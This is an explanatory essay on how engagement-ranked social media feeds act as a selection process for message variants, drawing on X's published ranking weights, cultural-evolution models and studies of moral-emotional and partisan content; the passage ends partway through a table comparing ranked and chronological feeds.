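# Engagement Ranking as a Search for Persuasive Messages: Cultural Evolution, Message Testing and Influence Operations

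## What does it mean to say that a feed selects messages?

Most large social media platforms order their feeds by engagement ranking. Software predicts how likely each user is to like, answer, share or keep watching each item, and puts the items with the highest predicted engagement near the top. People who post can also see the reactions, and many copy, reword and repost whatever did well. Together, ranking and copying amount to a selection process in which some versions of a message multiply and others disappear. Researchers in cultural evolution, computer science and political communication study what this process favours and whether somebody could use it deliberately to find persuasive messages.

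An invented case shows it at small scale. A rumour goes round a town that the council means to close the public swimming pool. Five residents post it on the same afternoon:

- One quotes the council's minutes, which mention a review of leisure spending.
- One posts a photograph of a children's swimming lesson, captioned "Last summer?"
- One asks the neighbours what they would do with the site if the pool went.
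- One sets the closure beside the cost of the council's new offices.
- One writes only that the pool is finished and that everybody should pass it on.

These are five message variants, versions of the same underlying message that differ in wording, framing, image or format. Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress and how to describe it. The photograph frames the closure as an issue about children, while the post about the offices frames it as one about money.

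The feed shows each variant to about 200 people nearby. The photograph gets 40 likes, 16 reposts and 2 replies. The question about the site gets 8 likes, 2 reposts and 6 replies, and the other three get a handful of likes between them. The feed then shows the photograph and the question to about 5,000 people each, while the rest stay near 200. One man who has seen several of the posts saves the photograph and posts it again with a new caption: "New offices for them. Where do ours learn to swim?" In the second round his version does better than every post it borrowed from, and the feed shows it to 20,000 people. By the next evening most of the town knows the closure as a story about children and offices. Hardly anyone has seen the minutes, and the spread of the posts has no bearing on whether the rumour is true.

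### How a feed puts posts in order

A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, argues that the big platforms' systems are far more alike than different. They gather candidate posts, predict the user's reactions to each one, combine those predictions into a score, then show the results and learn from how the user responds.

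X is the best-documented case, because the company has published much of its code. For *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of that code backwards from the finished timeline. They found that when a user opens the main "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A fixed rule drops anything older than 48 hours. In its notes on the 2026 version, X describes a single model that ranks posts from followed accounts and strangers together.

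A model then estimates the probability that this user will like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on. One of the models in Bekavac and Mayer's audit makes 15 such predictions per post. The estimates rest mostly on past behaviour. Two users count as similar if they reacted to similar posts, and two posts count as similar if similar users reacted to them. The Knight essay calculates that somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. Platforms also use information about the content itself, but a model can predict quite well who will react to the swimming-pool photograph without information about whether the pool is closing.

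The predictions then have to become a single number, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities in this formula, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. In 2023 Twitter (now X) gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply to 5 and left the other two unchanged.

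That cut is enough to reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the model's predictions for the next viewer match the reaction rates from the first round of the rumour.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.315 | 0.23 |
| Question | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.435 | 0.18 |

With the older weights the question scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.435 and beats the photograph. With the newer ones its replies bring in only 0.15 where they used to bring in 0.405, and the photograph wins. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 7.5. Nobody in the town has behaved any differently. (The probabilities are generous. On most platforms a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, according to the Knight essay, but the order depends only on how the numbers compare with one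 another.)

Because the formula adds up weighted reactions, one kind of reaction can replace another at a fixed rate. A reply was worth 27 likes under the 2023 weights and is worth 10 under the August 2026 weights, so a post that nobody wants to answer can make up for the missing replies with enough likes. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a given viewer will take an action, not the number of people who take it. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reviewed the August release for the Russian site SecurityLab. Copying the post's link has a weight of 20, and reporting the post to the moderators has a weight of −234. Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them. On average, the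 probability of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than the probability of a like, so the term for reports typically subtracts less than half of what the term for likes adds.

X then adjusts the scores. It multiplies those of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and marks down an author's second and third appearance in the same feed. The weights also change over time, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of platforms in general, so any set of numbers describes only one moment. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of X's code by a user named Mick, put the weight of a like at 0.708 by late 2026, up from 0.5 in August.

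Finally, the system shows the posts, records what people do, and uses those records to make its next predictions. But people react partly to the ranking itself. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) randomised the position of news articles and the engagement counts displayed beside them. Participants more often chose articles that were placed higher or showed larger counts. An early lead can therefore cause some of the later reactions that seem to justify it, so engineers have to separate a post's own appeal from the effect of being at the top.

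### What gets copied, and who does the selecting

Selection here means any process in which some variants are copied or shown more than others because of their traits. It requires variation (the versions differ), inheritance (a copy keeps the features of the version it came from) and differential copying (some versions leave more copies than others). A variant's fitness is the average number of further copies or showings it produces in one round. This concept and its equations come from biology.

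*Evolution in social media*, a chapter of the open textbook *Social Media, Ethics, and Automation*, finds all of this in ordinary posting. In one of its examples of variation, a trivia account asked people for the riskiest and least rewarding thing they had ever done, and Monica Lewinsky reposted the question with only an emoji of two eyes glancing sideways. People then shared the question together with her emoji, and the joke depended on having both. The man with the swimming-pool photograph also built on existing posts, but he drew on several at once, which living things with two parents cannot do.

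A post can also spread by luck. The Knight essay describes a simulation in which identical users pass on whatever they see with a fixed probability. The same post reaches many more people in one run than in another, even though the users haven't changed. One runaway success is therefore only weak evidence that a post's wording helped it spread, and repeated success with different audiences is much better evidence.

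Three selectors are at work on the rumour, and they respond to different things.

**Users who share** a message have at least glanced at it, and they have their own reasons. They may find it funny or outrageous, or think that passing it on will make them look clever. On Twitter before 2016, these users did nearly all the selecting, because a post spread beyond its author's followers when somebody decided to share it.

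**The ranking system** allocates views according to predicted reactions. It compares far more candidate messages than any person could, and does so before most of the audience has seen any of them. It also gives small gestures a larger effect. If a woman likes a photograph because her sister posted it, she has not chosen to show it to anyone, but the system uses her like to help predict what strangers will do.

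**The author or operator** keeps what worked. The resident who asked the question sees that it got six replies and asks another the next day. A more methodical poster can run an A/B test, which shows different variants to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" because people who post learn from it which messages spread, and over time this changes the stock of messages available to everybody, including people whom no single post has persuaded.

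The operator does not have to be a resident. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public discussion that usually hides who is behind it. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. One office could have written all five posts about the pool under five invented names, and kept the one that performed best to use in the next town. The weighted sum would be the same unless another part of the platform's software caught the accounts.

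### Engagement, attention and persuasion

The numbers so far don't measure belief. Engagement means recorded reactions to a message, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Attention means taking in a message. Persuasion is a change that a message causes in what someone believes, wants or does, measured by comparison with people who did not see it. The three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

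The woman who liked her sister's photograph without reading the caption supplied only engagement. A passenger on a bus reads the post about the offices on a stranger's phone and thinks about it all the way home, but her opinions don't change. She paid attention, and no platform recorded it. A third resident scrolls past the rumour six times in a week without stopping and doesn't remember seeing it. When somebody asks him about the pool, he says he supposes it is closing, which he would not have said otherwise. If residents who never had the posts in their feeds are less likely to say this, the posts persuaded people who barely noticed them.

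The combined attention of a whole town also determines what people talk about. A rumour can come up in every conversation for a week without changing people's opinions of the council.

Platforms have tried to measure attention more directly. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because misleading thumbnails had become so common. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Musk, X's owner, described new models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. Both platforms' measures track attention better than likes do. But reading time can't distinguish people who agree with a post from people who read it to the end in order to disagree.

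Testing whether a feed persuades people requires a separate experiment, and results so far are mixed. In one experiment that Clementson cites, researchers altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election. This changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. In a later experiment on X, summarised by Nature Asia, people assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more and adopted more conservative policy priorities. But moving people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect on their views. A feed can therefore shift some opinions in some settings, but the amount of engagement it produces doesn't reliably indicate when it will.

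### A weak claim and a strong one

The statement that feeds select messages can be a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim is that feeds favour some framings over others. The strong claim is that feeds, combined with generative models (software that writes text or makes images on request), find framings that defeat resistance. Resistance here means anything that stops a message from spreading or persuading: doubt, counter-argument, correction, moderation or detection.

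Even the weak form could be false. The Knight essay cites a 2016 attempt to predict how often people would retweet a given tweet. The best model explained no more than half of the variation, and it did hardly better than a model that used only information about the author. If wording made no difference to reach, there would be nothing for a feed to select. But an average advantage far too small to predict how one post will do can still add up over thousands of posts. Experiments are needed to find out which messages have such an advantage.

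The strong form requires much more. Models have to supply variants that people would not have written, or would have written too slowly, and reaction data has to steer the models towards better ones. The winning messages have to change minds as well as collect likes, while other people push back. Some of that pushback comes from the ranking formula. Mick found labels in X's code for posts that fish for replies. X says such posts get no credit for their predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was live. With that label, the score of the question about the pool site would fall from 0.18 to 0.03, and its author would have to look for another wording.

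The sections that follow test both forms, because people often offer evidence for the weak one as though it settled the strong one.

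## How closely does this process resemble evolution?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins compared messages to genes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he coined the word "meme" for an idea or message that people pass on and that changes along the way. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) note in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, a study of copied posts on Facebook, that he suggested memes were living structures technically, not just metaphorically. For this to be literally true, people would have to copy ideas almost as faithfully as cells copy DNA.

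Most researchers who followed him wanted the mathematics without that requirement. In the 1980s Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and then Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, adapted the models of population genetics to beliefs and customs. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, single out two of the processes that Boyd and Richerson modelled. In content bias, people adopt some variants more readily than others, without altering them. Parents do something like this when they choose a baby's name. In guided variation, people alter what they have learned, tending to change it in the same direction, and pass on the result. Only content bias is a form of selection. It has no effect if everybody already has the same variant, whereas guided variation can still shift the whole population to a new one.

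The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought that culture is shaped mainly by how people alter what they pass on. Hardly anybody retells Cinderella word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother are still in the story. Sperber's explanation is that these details are easy to remember, so people who rebuild the story from memory tend to put them back in. He used the term "cultural attractors" for the versions that retellings drift towards. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, treat selection as a special case of attraction, in which items spread mainly by producing more of their own kind.

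Alberto Acerbi brought this debate to digital media. Acerbi (2023), in *Digital Culture*, points out that the internet lets people copy from an almost unlimited number of others and makes exact copying nearly effortless. That ought to strengthen the case for selection. But Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, argues that researchers should ask why people post. People may want to look competent or to show which side they are on, and spreading information is often a by-product.

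### The replicator equation

The simplest model of selection tracks each variant's share, meaning its fraction of all the copies or showings in a round:

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

Mean fitness is the average over all variants, weighted by their shares. Dividing by it keeps the shares adding up to 100%. Suppose three captions for the same photograph start with a third of the showings each, and have fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Mean fitness is then 1.133, so the third caption's share in the next round is 33.3% × 1.3 / 1.133 = 38.2%. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

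| After round | Caption A (1.0) | Caption B (1.1) | Caption C (1.3) | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.133 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 32.4% | 38.2% | 1.147 |
| 5 | 15.8% | 25.5% | 58.7% | 1.202 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 14.9% | 79.3% | 1.253 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 96.1% | 1.292 |

A 30% advantage in each round compounds to nearly fourteen to one after ten rounds. If each caption starts with 100 copies, B then has 259 and C has 1,379, so B's share of the copies shrinks even though its number grows.

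The model assumes enough copies for luck to average out, a constant fitness for each caption, and no fourth caption. Under those conditions, mean fitness rises towards 1.3 but can never exceed it.

### Why selection counts as search

The same arithmetic describes learning from evidence. Suppose a woman has a bent coin and thinks it equally likely that the coin lands heads 50%, 55% or 65% of the time. She tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. Under Bayes' theorem, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of ten heads if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Since 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65 are in the same ratio as 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, the three hypotheses end up with probabilities of about 6%, 15% and 79%.

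Harper noticed this match in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi noticed it independently in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Shalizi also connected it to the multiplicative-weights algorithm, a standard method for deciding whose advice to follow. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* explains the algorithm with a panel of experts who advise each day on whether to buy a stock. The algorithm raises each expert's weight by a small factor if the expert was right, lowers it if the expert was wrong, and then rescales the weights.

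| Selection | Bayesian learning | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variant's share | Probability of a hypothesis | Weight given to an expert |
| Fitness | Chance the hypothesis gave to the evidence | Factor earned by the latest advice |
| Mean fitness | Overall chance of the evidence | Total used for rescaling |
| New share | Updated probability | New weight |

The multiplicative weights algorithm exactly matches the replicator equation when the factor applied to each option's weight equals that option's fitness. Programmers often choose a different factor, and *Game changing mutation* reports that with one well-studied choice, the algorithm does not even approximate the equation.

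Selection is therefore search in the sense that each candidate has a score and a fixed rule shifts showings towards the candidates with higher scores. *Making the most of potential* (Edhan, Hellman and Nehama, 2021) restates the classical result for organisms that copy themselves without mutation. If fitness is constant, mean fitness rises until the fittest type present has taken over, even if nobody is looking for that type.

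But the search selects only for what the score measures. The woman with the coin comes to favour the hypothesis that best predicted her evidence, while a feed favours the captions that drew the most reactions. A false caption with fitness 1.3 will therefore displace a true one with fitness 1.1.

The match is also limited to pure selection in infinitely large populations, and fails once mutation produces new types, as Iacovacci (2026) notes in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*. He repeats Shalizi's point that Bayesian updating is one instance of the replicator equation, and that many processes that follow the equation are not Bayesian. Harper points out that a variant's fitness can depend on which other variants are around, as when a joke stops working because everybody has heard it. In Bayesian updating, the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis does not depend on how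 probable the rival hypotheses are.

### Separating selection from rewriting

The replicator equation assumes exact copying. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, allows for changes along the way. It follows the average of any measurable trait, such as a message's length:

change in average trait = selection term + copying term

selection term = covariance of fitness and trait / mean fitness

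copying term = average of (fitness × change in trait during copying) / mean fitness

The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, and negative if they tend to have lower fitness. The copying term counts changes to successful variants more heavily, because those variants leave more copies.

Suppose captions A, B and C have 60, 40 and 20 words, an average of 40, and the shorter captions have higher fitness. After one round of exact copying, the average falls to 38.2 words, so the selection term is −1.8. If everybody who copies a caption also adds "Please share this", the copying term is +3 and the average rises to 41.2 words instead. Somebody who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that longer captions spread better.

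This split is always possible because the equation is true by definition. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes the equation as notation for dividing up a change, so it cannot be used alone to determine what caused the change.

Iacovacci proposes treating each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the untreated control and the altered offspring as the treated case. The difference in their fitness is the effect of the mutation, provided that mutations occur regardless of whether they will help. Random errors in DNA roughly meet that condition, but edits to posts usually don't, because people make changes they expect to work. A skilled writer with a large following may also edit more often than others, in which case comparing the edited post with the original mixes the effect of the edit with the effect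 of the editor. An A/B test avoids this by showing each version to a randomly chosen group.

Iacovacci also applies the equation to fitness itself. The selection term then equals the variance in fitness (how much it varies across copies) divided by mean fitness. It can't be negative, and it is zero when all variants are equally fit. In the caption example, selection adds 0.014 to mean fitness in the first round but only 0.007 in the eleventh, because by then most copies are the same. Selection reduces the variation it depends on, so the search stalls unless new variants appear.

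### Three ways to search

In blind mutation and selection, new variants arise by accident. Most are no better than the originals, and some are worse. The method needs enough copies and enough rounds, but no information about why a message works. It is slow. If one post in a thousand has fitness 1.3 and the rest have fitness 1.0, the better version needs 27 rounds to make up more than half of the total.

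A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among fixed options with unknown payoffs. It has to balance showing what has done best so far against testing the others, in case an early result was luck. In Thompson sampling, a popular version, the chance of picking an option equals the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. If caption C has a 79% chance of being the best, it goes to about 79% of the next viewers and the other captions divide the rest. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) points out that a generalized version of this method has the same form as Bayesian inference, and so is closely related to the replicator equation. A bandit algorithm wastes fewer showings on weaker options than a fixed test would, but it can't create new options.

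Gradient training improves a system's score by adjusting its numbers, called parameters. If the score changes smoothly with the parameters, calculus gives the direction in which a small adjustment improves it fastest. The program takes a small step in that direction and calculates again. Frank shows that gradient training and natural selection share a mathematical form, in which a push towards better performance is multiplied by a term that rescales it. For natural selection, that term is the variation already present in the population. If every caption has 20 words, selection can't shorten them, even if readers would prefer 10, but a gradient can point towards versions that nobody has produced yet.

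However, gradient training needs a slope that a program can calculate, and a live audience's yes-or-no clicks don't provide one. One solution is to train on a reward model, which predicts how well a text will score. Another is to test variants and use the results to estimate which direction improves the score. Frank describes a method of this kind, CMA-ES, which generates random variants around its current best guess, tests them and moves towards those that did well. It also keeps the variants spread out enough for the search to continue, whereas natural selection tends to use up variation.

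A social media feed combines parts of these methods. The ranking system adjusts how often it shows each existing post, as a bandit algorithm does. People supply new variants, partly by accident and partly on purpose, and language models can supply them too.

### What happened to copied texts on Facebook

Adamic and colleagues had unusually good data on how people copy and alter messages. Before Facebook introduced its share button, people had to copy and paste a text into a status update to pass it on, and many changed something when they did. The researchers collected English-language updates from April 2009 to October 2011 that contained instructions such as "copy" or "repost". They grouped these by shared four-word sequences and found 4,087 large memes, which together appeared in more than 460 million posts.

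To work out who had copied whom, the researchers linked each post to the most similar earlier post by one of the user's friends. They counted a post as a mutation if its text differed from everything those friends had posted. One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked people who agreed to make it their status for the rest of the day. More than 470,000 people posted one version word for word. Another 60,000 put "thinks that" at the front, so the sentence followed on from their name. Overall, 11% of the copies of this meme introduced a change. A handful of other memes changed in more than half of their copies, typically because they asked people to add something of their own, such as their children's birth weights.

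Within each meme, a few variants were enormously popular and most were rare. In 121 of the 123 memes with more than 100,000 variants each, the popularity of variants fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2. In the simplest distribution of this kind, half of all variants appear once, one in ten has at least ten copies and one in a hundred has at least a hundred.

Some variants of a meme can become far more popular than others without strong selection. Adamic and colleagues reproduced this pattern with the Yule process, a model in which every existing copy is equally likely to be copied next, whichever variant it is, and each new copy has a fixed probability of differing from its source. Early variants have more copies, and so more chances to be copied again. For 876 memes that spread mainly between friends, the mutation rate alone almost perfectly predicted how unequal the variants'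 popularity would be (a correlation of −0.97). The researchers concluded that most variants were neutral, meaning that their changes neither helped nor hurt their spread. The most popular variants also mutated as often as the others, so the memes were not converging on an ideal wording.

Some selection also took place. Variants containing "please post this as" averaged 2.6 times as many copies as variants of the same meme without it. Variants with stray text from Facebook's buttons averaged a quarter as many copies as those without it. A challenge of the form "95% of you won't copy this" raised the average from about 7 copies to 11. This challenge appeared in 144 memes, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had.

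The largest of these advantages are probably overstated, because the researchers listed the phrases with the highest ratios out of a great many. Many of the phrases that did best were requests to copy the text or appeals to people who already agreed with it, and neither kind gives a reader a reason to change their mind about health care.

Different groups also passed on different versions, and the meme reached people who would not have posted the original. Users who posted the health care version averaged −0.87 on a scale of stated politics from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Those who posted a version saying that nobody should go without a beer averaged 0.22, and those who posted one attacking "Obamacare" averaged 0.96.

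*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) objects that the share button has made this kind of copying obsolete. The button removes accidental changes, but people still rework each other's posts, and TikTok has tools for doing it. The warning about luck also applies beyond Facebook. Acerbi's 2023 chapter reports that Carrignon and colleagues compared several models of copying with data on how true and false rumours spread on Twitter. The model that fit the data best had people copying at random, with none of the preferences the researchers tested.

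### Objections to the comparison

Mutations in DNA arise whether or not they will help the organism, while people edit a post because they expect the edit to work. The replicator equation doesn't depend on where variants come from, and the Price equation puts deliberate edits in the copying term, so the description of changing shares still holds. But it can't show that selection produced a well-made message, which may have been just as good in its author's first draft. It is also easy to mistake differences in what people post for differences in what audiences prefer. Acerbi's 2026 article gives the example of research papers by women, which get less attention on social media than papers by men. Peng and colleagues (2025) found that women are much less likely to promote their own papers, even after allowing for status and productivity, so the gap in attention may not reflect readers' preferences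 alone.

Sperber's objection is more fundamental, because it questions whether people copy messages at all. Claidière and colleagues imagine an English-speaking community that borrows the Latin word "data" and pronounces it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more of the same kind, so neither has an advantage in copying. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which sounds more English, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". The community ends up saying "day-ta" 86% of the time, entirely because people convert "dar-ta" into "day-ta" more often than the reverse.

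Theorists disagree about whether selection or attraction determines what a population ends up believing when both are present. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a model by Joseph Henrich and Boyd in which people's ideas about the moon drift towards one of two attractors, either that it has intentions or that it is a big rock. If people are even slightly more likely to learn from those who think it is a rock, everybody eventually agrees with them, however strong the pull of the other idea. Claidière and Sperber replied that this result holds only because selection favours one of the attractors. If it favours a mixture of the two ideas, people keep turning the mixture into one or the other, so the population never settles on the mixture.

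Experiments suggest that retelling and selection both matter. Eriksson and Coultas passed stories along chains of people and found that disgusting details lasted longer than mild ones, both when participants retold the stories from memory and when they could only choose which stories to pass on unaltered. Choosing seems to have had the larger effect, since no mild material remained at the end of the choice-only chains.

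Much of the copying on a platform is exact. Sharing a post or showing it again reproduces it character for character, so the replicator equation suits this copying better than it suits folk tales. Acerbi objects in the 2026 article that fidelity explains little online, because every post is equally easy to copy. But in that case, differences in how far posts spread must come from selection, through what people choose and what the software ranks highly. The evolutionary description therefore holds for shares and showings, but only partly for posts that people rewrite, where researchers must also measure the copying term. It is weakest for what people tell each other in conversation. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that ideas pass between people more through argument and selective trust than through imitation.

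Anyone counting copies must also decide which texts are the same message. Two tellings of Cinderella can have the same plot and hardly a sentence in common. Adamic and colleagues had to choose a threshold of similarity for grouping texts, and some texts crossed the boundaries between groups. For example, somebody pasted a message against bullying together with one about a sick child, and more than 10,000 people copied the combination exactly. Whether a change counts as selection can even depend on the choice of unit. In one experiment, people passed along sets of stories, and those about social life survived while the others disappeared. This is selection if the unit is a single story, but if the unit is the whole set that a person remembers, each person has altered what they received.

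Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that biologists also use several definitions of a gene and choose between them according to the question. Defining the unit is hardly a problem for a ranking system, because every post has its own identifier in the database, so the evolutionary description still holds for posts. Framings have no such identifier, and two researchers may disagree about whether a post uses a particular one. A result about framings therefore deserves confidence only if it holds under more than one reasonable way of sorting them.

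A message's fitness also depends on who sees it. According to a commentary on the website Cognition and Culture, posts about sex attract attention but do badly on a public Facebook page, where people avoid being seen reacting to them. Business news does better on LinkedIn than on Facebook. Audiences also change over time, partly because they have already seen the message.

The replicator equation still applies if fitness varies from round to round, but the caption with the higher average fitness can lose. Suppose one caption has fitness 1.5 with a weekday audience and 0.7 with a weekend audience, while another has 1.05 with both. The first has the higher average, at 1.10. But after one round with each audience, its copies have multiplied by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, and the second caption's by 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.10. Edhan and colleagues prove that however fitness varies, the population's long-run growth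 rate matches that of the best single type, chosen with hindsight. This is a weaker guarantee than the one for constant fitness, because the best type overall may never be the best for the current audience. Calling a caption "fit" therefore requires specifying the audience and the period.

The last objection is that explaining a post's spread by its fitness is circular if the only evidence of its fitness is that it spread. Frank accepts this when the equations are used only for description, with fitness defined as the new share divided by the old one. Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring fitness first and then using it to predict. They could show the three captions to random samples of users, estimate their fitness at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and forecast that the third will have about 79% of the showings after ten rounds with a similar audience. If it gets 40%, something in the estimates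 or the assumptions was wrong.

Content alone has so far predicted engagement only modestly. Acerbi (2026) finds that models of online engagement typically explain between 10% and 20% of the variation where studies report the figure directly, and sometimes much less. Explaining a post's spread by selection is not circular if researchers measure its fitness beforehand, but calling a post "fit" only after it has gone viral just restates that it spread.

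## Which messages do people and ranking systems favour?

For about 25 years, psychologists have looked for traits that help a message spread, first in stories people told one another and later in posts ranked by software.

### What people pass on

In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg (2001) tested whether urban legends spread because people find them true or useful, or because of the feeling they evoke, in this case disgust. People were more willing to pass on disgusting stories, even after the researchers allowed for how true the stories seemed. When the researchers wrote more and less disgusting versions of the same legends, people preferred to pass on the most disgusting version. Stories with more disgusting details also appeared more widely on websites that collected urban legends.

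The rewritten legends are the best part of this evidence because they are variants of the same message, with the same plot but different levels of disgust. The story chains of Eriksson and Coultas support the same conclusion.

Researchers studying social media usually collect posts that people have already written, count certain kinds of words, and check whether posts with more of them spread further. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion", in tweets about same-sex marriage, gun control and climate change. Each extra word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion.

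Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result in the original data and then applied the method to six other sets of tweets, on subjects from Covid-19 to Brexit. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two of the six. In the Covid-19 tweets, the advantage fell from 15% to 1%, too small to detect, once they controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers.

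They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. Tweets with more of these letters got more retweets in four of the six sets. In five of the six, the number of these letters predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did. People don't retweet posts because of these letters, so some other difference between the tweets must have produced the pattern. Some other difference could also explain the link between moral-emotional words and retweets.

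In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study on 849,266 messages with a preregistered method and found an advantage of 15% per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found an average advantage of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The correlation therefore recurs, though the pooled average is only a little over half the original estimate. Pooling doesn't remove the problem that Burton and colleagues raised, because the pooled results are also correlations.

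Experiments in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) support a causal effect of moral-emotional language, at least on what people say they would share. When partisans shared messages in this language, other people saw them as more committed to their own side, but less open-minded and less worth talking to across party lines. Wording that helps a post spread among people who already agree may therefore make whoever shares it a worse messenger to everyone else.

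### Naming the other side

Mentions of political opponents correlate much more strongly with sharing. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted names of politicians from each party, labels such as "leftist" and "right-wing", and several kinds of emotional language.

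| Each extra word of this kind | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| Refers to political opponents | +67% |
| Refers to the author's own side | No reliable change |
| Expresses negative emotion | +14% |
| Is both moral and emotional | +10% |
| Expresses positive emotion | −5% |

The figure for opponents was higher for members of Congress (99%) than for news outlets (41%).

Although the paper's title refers to animosity, the word count measures only mentions of the other side. For example, one of the most shared Facebook posts from liberal outlets announced President Trump's impeachment. It mentions the other side without insulting it, and people may have shared it simply because it was big news. The evidence of hostility comes from readers' reactions, as each out-group word was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions. The researchers also checked that the result did not depend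 on Trump's name. When they counted only party labels, the increase was 91% per word.

A more recent study, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, comes closer to measuring attacks themselves. Across millions of posts by members of Congress, partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements.

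In some settings, people share positive messages more than negative ones. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* (2022) found that each positive word in tweets mentioning Covid-19 research papers went with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no detectable difference. Rathje and colleagues note that the most-emailed New York Times articles also tend to be positive. People have different reasons for forwarding an article to a friend than for reposting an attack where a party's supporters will see it.

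In a broader account, William Brady, who led the work on moral contagion, and other colleagues argue that people are biased towards learning from prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional (PRIME) information. Prestigious information comes from people with success or standing, and in-group information comes from or concerns one's own side. These biases may have developed because they were useful. But a ranking system trained to hold attention will show people more PRIME content than they would otherwise see, because such content holds attention. Users may then misjudge what others think, and conflict may increase.

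Share counts can't test this account's claim about ranking. Most of the posts in Rathje and colleagues' data had already passed through a ranked feed, so the share counts reflect how the software ranked posts as well as what users chose to share. People who enjoy angry posts may also follow angry accounts. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to compare a person's ranked feed with what that person would have seen without ranking.

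### What ranking adds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made that comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

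The table gives the differences between the feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically varied in the chronological feed. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Participants' ratings | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
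| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of own side | +0.08 |
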